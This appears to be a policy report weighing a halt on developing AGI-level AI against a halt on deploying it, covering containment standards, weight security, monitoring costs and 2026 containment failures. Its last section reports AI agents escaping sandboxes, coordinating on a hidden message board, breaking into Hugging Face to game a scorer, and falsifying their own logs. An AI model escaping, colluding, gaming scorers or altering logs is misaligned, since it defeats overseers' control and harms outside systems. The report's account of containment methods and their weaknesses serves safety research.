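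A development halt still leaves some temptation, because the chips and the engineers would remain. Scher and colleagues concede that a country might break out quickly under their agreement. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might stretch the breakout time to a decade or more, but people would lose the AI they already use. MIRI's proposal therefore leaves some risk in order to keep present benefits, and supporters of a deployment halt want to make the same sort of trade with a more dangerous system.

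### Licences for particular experiments

Critics of the research ban reply that it would slow the work that could end the halt, because safety researchers need capable systems as well as time. A decade of work on weak models could be less useful than a year of work on a strong one.

Scher and colleagues doubt that AGI-level systems would help enough with alignment. Early ones might not be able to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. Researchers would also need an aligned system or a way to get useful work from a misaligned one, and it is hard to be confident of having either. This view is perhaps too pessimistic about some kinds of help. People can check a mathematical proof without trusting the system that produced it, for example, although a system's advice on whether its successor is safe is much harder to check.

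Licensing particular experiments could meet the need for systems to experiment on. Under MIRI's agreement, the coalition's technical body could make exceptions for safety evaluations and other work it considered safe, and could allow supervised training runs above the 10<sup>24</sup> limit. A team of safety researchers that needed a larger model to make progress could apply to the body, which could ask independent experts whether the experiment was necessary and then supply the computing power in a monitored facility. If only deployment were halted, the team could go ahead unless somebody had a reason to stop it.

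Licences would work best for experiments well below AGI level, such as training a somewhat larger model to see whether a safety method still works. A licence to build an AGI-level system would bring back the risks of escape, self-acceleration and theft that the ban is meant to prevent, and would closely resemble MAGIC. The choice between the two halts depends heavily on how much researchers can still learn from weaker models. If the important failures appear only at AGI level, a strict development halt could last for decades without producing the evidence needed to end it.

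## The case against holding AGI-level systems back

Opponents of a halt agree that researchers learn most from real systems, but they want the public to use those systems too. Many accept that AGI-level AI is dangerous. They argue that its makers cannot find all its faults in a laboratory, and that everyone else will be less prepared for it if they have never used it.

### Learning from release

OpenAI calls its policy iterative deployment. It releases a series of gradually stronger systems and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), writes in *Our principles* that "society needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability". The reasoning goes like this:

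1. Testers cannot think of everything that people will do with a system, so they miss some of its faults.
2. When the developer releases the system, a much larger and more varied group of people comes across those faults.
3. The developer corrects them and adds them to the tests for the next system.
4. If the next system is only a little more capable, most of the lessons still apply, and any new faults should do limited harm.
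5. Meanwhile, governments, schools and businesses get used to each system before a stronger one arrives.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap, and practised for it by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need. The company now expects AGI to be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". But a small increase in ability might let a system deceive the people overseeing it, and years of experience with its honest predecessors would then be falsely reassuring. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people will be able to trick them, and that many existing safety schemes will then stop working. OpenAI itself describes the lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive.

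Altman defended the policy again at a conference on November 18, 2026. He said facing reality was the only known way to make the technology safe, and described the break-ins by OpenAI's agents as learning experiences, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese account of a *New York Times* report. Katz (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* that he also said the race between companies called for more caution. Unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face break-in, which makes it an awkward example of learning from deployment.

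A better example comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and restored limited access. When the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only minor ones.

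OpenAI presents this as support for iterative deployment, and it does show that real use exposes faults that tests miss. But it supports a halt that permits monitored internal use equally well, because the company found these faults before releasing the model. Still, an AI company's employees are an unusual group. Their experience won't show how a system affects a lonely teenager or what a determined fraudster can get it to do, and a government could learn very little from it about how AGI affects the job market.

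Attackers also learn from a release. Criminals can try thousands of ways around a released system's safeguards and share the ones that work. When the developer blocks one method, the criminals still know a good deal about how to find the next. The developer learns too, but that justifies release only if the harm done before each correction is tolerable. It was tolerable with early chatbots, whose mistakes were mostly embarrassing. If an AGI-level system helped someone make a dangerous pathogen, an update a week later would be of little use.

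Iterative deployment doesn't have to be fast, though. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. Altman now calls that worry misplaced but credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, disputes the company's account, arguing that the staged release was already iterative deployment and that the caution was justified, according to Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety*. If Brundage is right, a company can deploy iteratively and still wait a long time between stages.

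OpenAI has also repeatedly said that it might hold systems back. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that the company would change its plans significantly if the dangers of deployment came to outweigh the benefits. In 2026, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary (Altman and Pachocki, *Built for broad benefit*). The two sides therefore disagree mainly when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI would then normally release the system, while supporters of a halt would wait.

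### Withholding defences

In October 2026, developers disclosed critical flaws that AI systems had found in some of the internet's core software. Dean Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*, describes these disclosures as part of an urgent effort to make software more secure. Ball works for OpenAI but was giving his own views. He expects that each time AI gains another ability that can be used for good or ill, people will again have to hurry to use it well before somebody uses it badly.

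The argument against a halt is that an AI system that can find software flaws helps engineers repair them as well as helping criminals exploit them. If the best systems stay in a laboratory, engineers have to work with weaker ones. A hostile state that has built its own strong system may then find flaws that the engineers missed.

AI has found flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Discussing them in Cheeky Pint's interview *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), Altman predicted that the internet contains many more serious flaws than people expect. He thinks engineers may have to redesign basic parts of it, such as operating systems and routers, and that AI makes this enormous job feasible. The interviewer, John Collison, asked whether it had been a mistake to train models for this kind of work. The question is fair, since AI companies have helped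 create the threat they now offer to defend against. Altman conceded that the industry had not explained well why the technology's potential downsides were worth it.

In medicine, defences take longer to build. *Our principles* warns that a highly capable model might make it easier to create a new pathogen, and calls for countermeasures that work against any pathogen. Better air filtration is one example. A company can send out a software fix in a day, but refitting a country's hospitals takes much longer, so a head start matters more. A halt would also delay ordinary treatments.

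The defensive argument is strong against a partial halt but weak against a secure worldwide one, because how much defenders need an AGI-level system depends on whether attackers have one. If a halt held everywhere and nothing leaked, attackers would have no AGI-level systems either, and defenders would face only the AI already on sale. If the halt bound only law-abiding companies, or if a thief copied the weights, defenders might have to use old tools against a much stronger attacker.

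Developers can also give defenders access before everyone else. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reported that OpenAI first offered Astra to selected cybersecurity and business customers. Anthropic restricted its release of Mythos Preview even more. Suppose a new system can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. If defenders get it three months before everyone else and repair 900, attackers start with 100 flaws to target instead of the 1,000 they would have had if everyone got it on the same day. The real advantage would be smaller, because some organisations take months to install a repair, and a published repair helps attackers find the flaw in the old version.

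A strict deployment halt would forbid this kind of early access. The drafters could make an exception, but each new partner would give thieves another target. It would be safer to keep the system in containment and send out only its work. For instance, programmers could submit their code to the facility, and its staff could return the corrected code. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* similarly suggests that the company might sometimes release technologies developed by an AI rather than the AI itself.

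This works best if outsiders can check the result without trusting the system. Doctors can test a vaccine in clinical trials no matter who or what designed it. Software repairs are harder to check, because a misaligned system could hide a new flaw in the code. A single facility could probably repair the most important shared software, but not the private systems of every hospital and town council.

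### Capability that arrives all at once

Overhang is capability that builds up unused during a halt and could arrive all at once when the halt ends. The online post *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?* reports AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's early version of the overhang argument. If governments restrict AGI research while computer hardware keeps improving, researchers will have far more computing power when they resume. Their first systems could then improve very quickly, which is probably more dangerous than gradual progress.

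Kokotajlo's argument was about a halt to AGI research. A deployment halt produces a different overhang, because researchers keep using the hardware to build stronger systems that nobody outside can use. Suppose capability doubles every six months inside the facility, and release stops for two years. There is time for four doublings, so the first new release is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 times as capable as the last. More generally:

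size of the jump = 2<sup>length of halt ÷ doubling time</sup>

| Months since the halt began | Best system inside | Best public system without a halt | Best public system with a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 18 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 24 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The public ends up with an equally capable system with or without a halt. A halt delivers it in one step instead of four, so people lose the six months they would have had to adjust to each of the first three. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman argued that a gradual transition lets people adapt the economy and pass regulations while the stakes are still fairly low. A leak late in the halt would be worse than a planned release, because people would face almost the same jump without any warning or evidence that the system was safe.

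The example assumes that progress in containment continues at its old speed. It might slow without customers' money and feedback, and if capability doubled only once a year, the jump would be fourfold. If AI sped up the research so that capability doubled every three months, the jump would be 256-fold. The example also assumes that nobody else releases a stronger system during the halt, and that the developer's last public system was its best. That last assumption is already false for Anthropic and OpenAI. If the best internal system were twice as capable as the public one when the halt began, the first new release would be 32 times as capable as the last release.

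The example also treats capability as a single quantity. A system that handles tasks sixteen times as long might not have sixteen times the effect on the world, and a small improvement could have an enormous effect if it let the system work without human help.

Supporters of a halt can reply that it could end gradually. The facility could keep its older versions and release the weakest of the new ones first. But suppose that, in the example, the facility releases the twice-as-capable version after two years and one further doubling every six months. If progress inside continues, the public's best system will always be one-eighth as capable as the facility's. If the facility instead releases a doubling every three months, the public catches up after eighteen months but has half as long to adjust to each step. Researchers could avoid this choice by making no further gains in capability while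 the halt is being lifted. The public would then catch up in eighteen months with a release every six months.

After the halt, the new system would be sixteen times as capable, but researchers would also have had two years to make it safer, so the chance of losing control of it might have fallen. That wouldn't help workers who lose their jobs or courts that have to decide who is liable for an AI's mistakes. Governments could spend the two years preparing for such problems, but they would be preparing for a system that hardly anyone outside the facility had used.

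### Power behind closed doors

If a halt allowed internal use, only the developers of an AGI-level system could benefit from it directly. In *Our principles*, Altman much prefers a future in which people hold power more widely to one in which a few companies use and control superintelligence. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* argues that "no one company or oligopoly" should control the economy. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* added that competition helps prevent such concentration of power, and called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, though with limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people.

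Stix and colleagues explain how a company's internal use of its AI could concentrate power. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers in an AI company. A company whose system can do their work gets ahead, builds a better system and gets further ahead. It also has less reason to sell its best system, because rivals could use it to catch up. Outsiders might see only weaker products, and not realise what had happened until the company had enough power to threaten democratic institutions. Stix and colleagues think companies may cut back on outside release for these reasons even if no law requires it. A deployment halt could therefore require companies to do something they already have reasons to do.

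Secrecy makes this worse by removing the public pressure that often leads companies to fix their products. As Kwon and Casper argue, the public also has a stake in internal systems because companies use them to build later products, and so decide internally what everyone else will get and when.

OpenAI has a financial interest in the argument because it sells access to its models. Selling access also spreads power less than it seems to, since customers use Astra on OpenAI's terms and the company keeps stronger models for itself. Publishing the weights would spread power much further, but it couldn't be undone. Wide access gives people some protection against a company that abuses its system, but it may give them none against a system that acts on its own. *Introducing AI Futures* acknowledges that not every risk begins with a malicious person.

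Governments could put inspectors inside the facility. Kwon and Casper point out that the US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and that drug companies must submit detailed plans and results before and during their trials. California's AI law requires only confidential summaries of the risks, not the underlying test data or any independent check. Stix and colleagues propose that companies tell selected government agencies what a system can do, and how they have made it safe, before internal use begins. In return, a government might offer access to energy and better security.

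OpenAI said in November that it was bringing in outside researchers from METR and Apollo Research to evaluate its models, 凤凰网 reported. But a company that invites evaluators can limit what they see or publish, so inspectors with legal powers would be in a much stronger position.

Even a good inspector might be unable to stop a company from gaining a decisive advantage. To prevent that, the halt would also have to restrict internal use. If a government ran the facility, the inspectors would have to be independent of that government too. According to Mills, some insiders favour a different compromise, in which the strongest models stay inside the leading companies and outsiders get products for business, science and mathematics. Customers would receive many of the benefits, but the companies could keep using the strongest models to pull further ahead.

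## What "contained research only" requires in practice

A deployment halt would first need written rules for what may enter and leave the research facility. Requiring only that the system stay inside isn't enough, because a leak can take three forms. The system can act on computers or people outside. A person, or the system itself, can copy its weights. And knowledge of how to build it can get out through a document, a conversation or a former employee's memory. Cutting the network connection does a lot to stop the system from acting outside and makes the weights harder to steal, but it doesn't stop a researcher from revealing too much at a conference.

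At least seven things cross the boundary of a working AI laboratory, and a halt needs a rule for each:

- network traffic
- software and data coming in
- code that the model writes
- staff, with their passwords and other credentials
- outside testers
- model weights
- results going out

### Why something has to get out

In a 2009 talk, the philosopher David Chalmers described a "leakproof singularity", in which researchers would create superintelligent AI inside a simulated world. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog post about the talk, lists the other rules: leave the AI no way out, give it no information from outside, and go slowly. Researchers would watch the simulation, but the AI could not see their reactions, because it might use them to persuade people to release it.

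Chalmers also recognised that such a box could never be perfect. If no information leaves it, nobody can find out what the AI has done, and the research is useless. But any information that people see may influence what they do next, including whether they let the system out. The facility therefore has to release some information, and its rules have to specify what is released, how much and who sees it.

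The ban on outside information is already out of date, because a language model learns a good deal about people and computers from its training text before anyone tests it. A facility can still withhold particular facts, such as who works there and how the barriers are built.

### What the first containment papers asked for

In their 2016 paper, Babcock and colleagues set out six requirements for an AGI container:

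- The system can communicate only through channels that its developers intended.
- It cannot alter the logs and other records of what it did.
- Automatic checks called tripwires shut it down if it behaves abnormally, and it can neither remove them nor study them in detail.
- Researchers can repeat a test with the same inputs and get the same result.
- Staff can restore the hardware to a clean state after each test.
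- Tests that run at the same time cannot exchange information.

An air gap, which means having no connection to outside networks, reduces the number of channels but doesn't protect the logs or the hardware. Researchers test a system to learn whether it is dangerous, but if it is, the test may be dangerous too. The container therefore has to hold a system considerably more intelligent than they expect.

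No software met all six requirements in 2016. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) reviewed the main products for isolating untrusted programs and noted that people had found critical flaws in every one within the previous two years. It therefore recommends several dissimilar barriers, so that one flaw doesn't open all of them, and alarms that let staff shut the system down after a failed escape attempt. The barriers also have to fit together. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (Pittman, Espinoza and Crosby, 2018) warns that measures designed separately can leave unguarded gaps between them.

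The guidelines would keep some information from the system, including personal details of the researchers. This conflicts with the part of safety research that teaches a system what people value, because the system would have to learn a lot about people and could use that knowledge to manipulate them. Babcock and colleagues left this problem for later work.

They expected companies in a race to accept only barriers that were a modest burden, since a company that adopted heavy containment would fall behind. A halt that bound every developer would weaken that objection, although companies might still race to have the best system ready for when it ended. They also regarded containment as a temporary way to test a system until it had better safety properties of its own, which is how supporters of a deployment halt want to use it.

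### Protecting the weights

The usual scale for the security of weights comes from RAND (2024), a US research organisation, whose researchers interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights*. They concentrated on weights partly because a file that takes up terabytes is fairly hard to move unnoticed. Each of their five security levels (SL) corresponds to a class of attacker:

| Level | Strongest attackers it should usually stop |
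|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations |

Actual security was far below the top of this scale. According to *Security*, a talk from May 2025, some AI researchers still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. In an essay for IFP, a US think tank, one of the 2024 report's authors later proposed a national sprint to reach SL5.

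*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from a nonprofit task force, is the most detailed account of what SL5 would involve. Security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it. It is meant to protect against an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft places the developer's whole research network behind an air gap. Inside that network, the weights sit in smaller "enclaves", which run only software that staff have tested and approved with a cryptographic signature.

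The enclave also has a physical limit on how fast data can leave it, which still works if every other defence fails. The arithmetic is simple:

time to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ maximum outgoing rate

If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 10 kilobytes a second, copying them takes 200 million seconds, or more than six years. That rate carries about 1,600 words a second, which is ample for people reading the model's answers. But if 30,000 AI agents (about as many as Anthropic runs internally) shared it, each would get about three words a minute.

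Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to work within the limit. The facility could remove the model's reasoning and send only its answers, or send a plan for weaker models outside the enclave to carry out. The monitoring software would then have to run inside the enclave, because the reasoning is part of what it checks.

The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Today's commercial AI chips lack some of the protections the draft requires, and chip makers need years to add them. Private companies may also be unable to vet their staff thoroughly enough without government help. A halt that began now would therefore have to postpone work on AGI-level systems for a couple of years or accept weaker protection for their weights.

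Even full SL5 would not amount to containment. The draft treats a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat, and many defences against spies would also work against such a model, but this version has no measures specific to misaligned models. A halt would also need the 2016 requirements, particularly the one about trustworthy logs.

### Network traffic, data and software

The strict rule allows no network traffic between the facility and the outside world. Under the SL5 draft, a developer could link several secure buildings with encrypted lines, but each enclave would have to fit inside one building. Staff would have to carry any larger transfer between enclaves on encrypted storage devices. This could prevent companies that have spread their chips around the country from training one model across several sites. Researchers would also lose conveniences such as looking things up online.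 Babcock and colleagues warned that frustrated developers might create their own connections to get around technical problems, so the facility needs enough staff and equipment to make a strict rule bearable.

The leading companies tightened their networks in 2026 but did not go this far. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI began to require stronger sandboxes for any job that runs code written by a model. It also added barriers meant to stop a single compromised program or service from opening a path on its own to the internet or to another internal network. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) also describes encryption and other protections for the weights of the company's more capable models. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic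 by default as a result of a security effort that began in April. That effort did not cover the tests of the company's models, which still relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

These rules are sensible for a company that has to stay online, but a halt on AGI-level systems should require the air gap. "By default" leaves room for exceptions, and a system that can find unknown software flaws might find one in the barriers too.

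Material brought into the facility also carries risks, because training data may contain text planted to corrupt the model and programs may contain hidden flaws. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a physically separate area while software screens it, with people reviewing at least a sample of what the software flags. They concede that nobody can yet reliably detect such material if a skilled attacker made it. The facility could reduce the risk by taking in less, for instance by accepting no new data once a run begins, but the researchers would then be working with old information.

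Software must be tested and signed before it runs next to the weights, and the draft forbids writing code interactively inside an enclave. An engineer who could normally fix a bug in ten minutes would have to submit the fix and wait for approval. This is probably one of the rules that would slow research most, because much of the work in a large training run is making such fixes.

### The model's code and the cost of watching it

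During reinforcement learning, a model writes and runs a vast number of short programs. Under the strict rule, each program runs in a confined machine with few privileges and no outside connection, and staff wipe the machine afterwards. The SL5 draft puts these machines outside the enclave so that faulty or malicious code never runs beside the weights.

Monitoring has to cover whatever the sandboxes miss. In OpenAI's new arrangement, simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small piece of text a model produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the alert involves a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another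 30 minutes that the alert is false.

An hour is quick for a human organisation but might be slow for an AI system that has found a way out. Anthropic built a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A contained AGI-level system needs both an instant check like this and a slower investigation, which will catch some things the check misses.

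OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. The company requires monitoring for all use of Astra with tools, and for all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools on models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. The added computing is substantial but manageable, and the 20% doesn't apply to the chips that adjust the model's weights.

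The total burden of rebuilding the laboratory was greater than that figure. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and on August 18 many of its Astra jobs were still waiting to move to the new environments, with safety work given priority. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. In April it had also frozen changes to its main reinforcement learning environments for roughly a month, during which staff flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments. Both companies had products to sell during this work. A facility built for containment from the start would avoid some of the disruption, but it would have no sales to pay for what remained.

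### Staff and outside testers

Thiergart and colleagues would sort staff into five levels of vetting. Only people at the top level could enter the secure area without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be there at all times. Two people would have to approve sensitive operations on the weights. The area would have no wireless devices and almost no windows.

Credentials need equally strict rules, because someone with the right key can use the model without entering the building. A few contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key that let them use Mythos Preview outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A strict facility would give each person access for one task and then withdraw it, and would give contractors no remote access.

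The system might also try to manipulate the staff. Babcock and colleagues point out that only a few people need to interact with it directly, so the facility can select and train them carefully, but those people could face extremely clever manipulation. Limiting conversations to a small group also makes the research slower and narrower, because specialists outside the group would have to ask their questions through someone in it.

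Outside testers create a harder problem, because the public needs somebody other than the developer to examine the system. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow these practices:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and its only outside connection leads to the model. The access keys stay outside the sandbox.
- Testers verify this arrangement before every evaluation.
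- They first check the sandbox for weaknesses, under close supervision, and have the model try to get out.
- They confirm that each task is solvable, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to look for something it shouldn't do.
- The instructions state which targets and actions the model may use.
- A live monitor that knows these limits ends the exercise if the model exceeds them.

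The instructions must also tell the model not to use the internet, rather than claim that it has no access. If that claim turns out to be false, the model may conclude that the real systems it has reached are part of the exercise. Anthropic allows some tests with internet access if both it and the tester can reliably detect and stop a model that goes too far.

Under a halt, testers should work inside the facility, on its machines. This removes the connection between the model and third parties' computers, which was the weak point in the cases that led Anthropic to write its list. It also makes testers depend on the developer for access, equipment and permission to publish, so they need a legal right to all three. Fewer organisations would take part, and those with their own specialised test systems would have to rebuild them on site.

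### Knowledge

The knowledge of how to build a system is harder to contain than its weights, because people can pass on much of it in conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's scale to cover such knowledge and identified 44 routes by which an outsider might obtain it. The experts consulted for the paper worried most about people, including employees who reveal something by accident.

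The low levels of protection mostly require good office practice. At the fourth level, which should stop most standard operations by leading states, the developer reviews publications and social media posts, restricts foreign travel, allows remote work only from approved places, and bans AI coding assistants that run on outside computers. At the fifth level, nobody does sensitive work from home, and some staff may have to live on site. No one may work in more than one of the most secret compartments.

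This last restriction probably harms the research most, since a good idea in AI often comes from combining two others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts disagreed about whether such measures were worthwhile. They also disagreed about shielded and soundproofed rooms. Former intelligence officials mostly thought the rooms essential, while some people from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

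The case for strict secrecy during a halt depends on whether outsiders may still train large models. A leaked method can help rivals immediately if they are free to train. It is less useful under a ban on outside training, although it might let somebody build a dangerous system with less computing power than inspectors look for.

### Three hard cases

#### Using the system to write code

A halt should let staff use the contained system to write code only for experiments on that system. The code should stay on confined machines inside the facility, and nobody should use it to train a more capable model. These two conditions would be easier to enforce than a judgement about each task's purpose. The system could then write a test of its own honesty, if people checked the test. It could not write the company's products, because any hidden flaw would leave the facility with the next software update.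 It could not write the facility's own security software either. That restriction would conflict with OpenAI's expectation that models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models. Older and weaker models would have to do that work instead.

A halt that ignored internal use would not have affected Model 2, an unreleased Anthropic system. The company disclosed in August that Model 2 was more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that it scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. He thinks it may be specialised for internal work.

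Containment would slow Anthropic's research. In August the company thought that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). If that was right, banning all AI help would at most have doubled the time a project took. Banning the use of only the contained system would slow research less, because staff could still use the models already on sale.

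#### Publishing findings

Outsiders can't judge whether the exit condition holds unless they see the evidence, so the facility should publish its test results, its failures and its methods for finding dangerous behaviour. It should withhold anything that would help somebody build a stronger system or build one more cheaply. Some findings belong to both groups, such as a training technique that makes a model more honest and more capable. Independent experts with access to the facility should read those findings in full and publish their conclusions without revealing the technique.

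Reviewers could easily abuse this power to bury embarrassing results, so they should have a fixed time to object, perhaps 30 days, and should have to give their reasons to somebody outside the developer. Safety researchers elsewhere would get the findings late and incomplete, and couldn't always reproduce them. That is a serious loss, because they normally catch mistakes by reproducing results.

#### Training other models on the system's output

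Developers can transfer some of a stronger model's ability to a weaker one by training the weaker model on the stronger one's answers, without access to the stronger model's weights. Anthropic already treats copying as a threat. Its September report named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese laboratories it accuses of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

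A company that trained its next product on the contained system's answers would be releasing part of that system. The halt should forbid this for any model that leaves the facility. Researchers could still train such models inside for experiments, but would have to contain them too. Developers would lose a cheap way to improve their products, and the rule would also block some harmless models, such as a small filter that recognises dangerous requests. An inspector could license exceptions for such models after testing what else they had learned.

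Short scientific results that people can check for themselves, such as a vaccine design, can leave containment under a looser rule, but that rule should not extend to a million worked answers to programming problems, even if every answer is correct.

### One training run, item by item

Suppose a facility trains one AGI-level system for 90 days on 20,000 chips. Half the chips run the model while it attempts tasks, and the rest adjust its weights, which take up 2 terabytes. The quantities below are invented, except for OpenAI's 20% estimate for monitoring.

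| What crosses the boundary | What the run needs | Rule | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Fast links between the chips | One building, no outside connection | No help from chips elsewhere |
| Data coming in | 50 million documents | Software screens all of them; people review the 0.1% it flags | 250 working days, at 200 documents a day |
| Software coming in | 60 fixes to the training code | Staff test and sign each one | 10 lost days, if ten fixes halt the run for a day each |
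| The model's code | Millions of short programs | Confined machines, live monitoring, then a wipe | 2,000 extra chips |
| Staff | One engineer on duty day and night | Two vetted people present | About eight full-time engineers instead of four |
| Outside testers | Two teams | They work on site and check the sandbox before each test | Each team rebuilds its tests |
| Weights | Stay in the enclave | At most 10 kilobytes a second may leave | Little room for agents outside the enclave |
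| Results | One safety report | Review within 30 days; no training of outside models on outputs | A month's delay and some missing detail |

Monitoring takes 2,000 chips for 90 days, or 180,000 chip-days. Waiting ten days for signatures leaves 20,000 chips idle, which wastes 200,000 chip-days. A slow approval process could waste as much chip time as all the monitoring uses, so hiring more people to test and sign code may be one of the cheapest ways to make containment tolerable. The number of people needed for document review depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the software flagged 1% of the documents instead of 0.1%, the facility would need about 28 reviewers for the whole run instead of three.

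The limit on outgoing data protects the weights well during the run. A thief who used the full limit for 90 days would get out only 78 gigabytes, about 4% of the file. But the facility will still hold the weights when the run ends, so the limit would have to stay in force for as long as the halt lasts.

The inventory has no such limit for knowledge. If 40 people know the whole method and a tenth of those remaining leave each year, about 16 will have left after five years. The facility can reduce that number by dividing the work so that fewer people learn the whole method, but it can't make a former employee forget it.

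## How containment has failed

In 2026, AI models being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, broke into outside computers or tried to. The models ran in sandboxes on networks much less strict than the facility just described, so these incidents don't establish whether strict containment would hold, but they are the best available evidence of how barriers fail in practice.

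Some models broke through a working barrier, while others found a connection that somebody had left open, by mistake or on purpose. Careful staff can close an open connection, but they may not be able to build a barrier that a capable system cannot break. It also matters whether the model was told to escape, because escaping on request shows that a model is able to escape, not that it would do so unasked.

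| Incident | The barrier | The model's instructions | Time before staff found out or stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face | Agents broke it | Solve hacking tasks in a sandbox | One team saw signs within days of the first internet access; the alert that exposed the attack came after 54 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview gets out of a sandbox | The model broke it | Escape | Until the model emailed a researcher |
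| Four incidents with Anthropic's models | Staff left the internet connected by mistake | Attack a fictional target | Up to about seven months |
| AISI's tests | Staff connected the internet on purpose | Attack a simulated network | Up to three days |

Most of these incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a tester hides secret information (the flag) on a computer and the model has to break in and find it. The exercises measure how dangerous a model's hacking skills are, so testers usually switch off the filters that would stop a released model from attacking anything.

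### Barriers that broke

In July, OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the agents could fetch software from an internal service that was connected to the internet. They exploited flaws in that service to get online, and also used it to leave messages for one another. OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release the research prototype that did most of the damage.

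OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the main dates:

- **May 12:** During a training run, an agent leaves a message for other agents.
- **May 26:** An agent reaches the internet.
- **July 4:** The agents' activity crashes the internal service. Staff rebuild it over the next few days, which wipes the messages, and restart the tests.
- **July 8:** Agents get online again and set up a new message board.
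- **July 11–13:** Agents break into Hugging Face's servers.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face announces the break-in.
- **July 19:** A security alert at OpenAI leads staff to the agents. The same day, agents gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.
- **July 20:** OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and saw some of the forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the July crash did not know how significant this was. CyberScoop reported that a monitoring tool also flagged the agents' activity on June 27 and that OpenAI let the run continue.

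Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the attack.

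Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right flags without doing the tasks, but they expected an automated scorer to check their method. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check the method, so the attack did not improve their scores.

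The agents often described the attack as unauthorised in their written reasoning. Even so, of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined in. Some refused, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data.

Agents also falsified parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. The false entries were all small in scale and apparently meant to fool the scorer rather than people. They break Babcock and colleagues' rule that a contained system cannot alter its own logs, so by that standard containment failed even where an agent never accessed Hugging Face.

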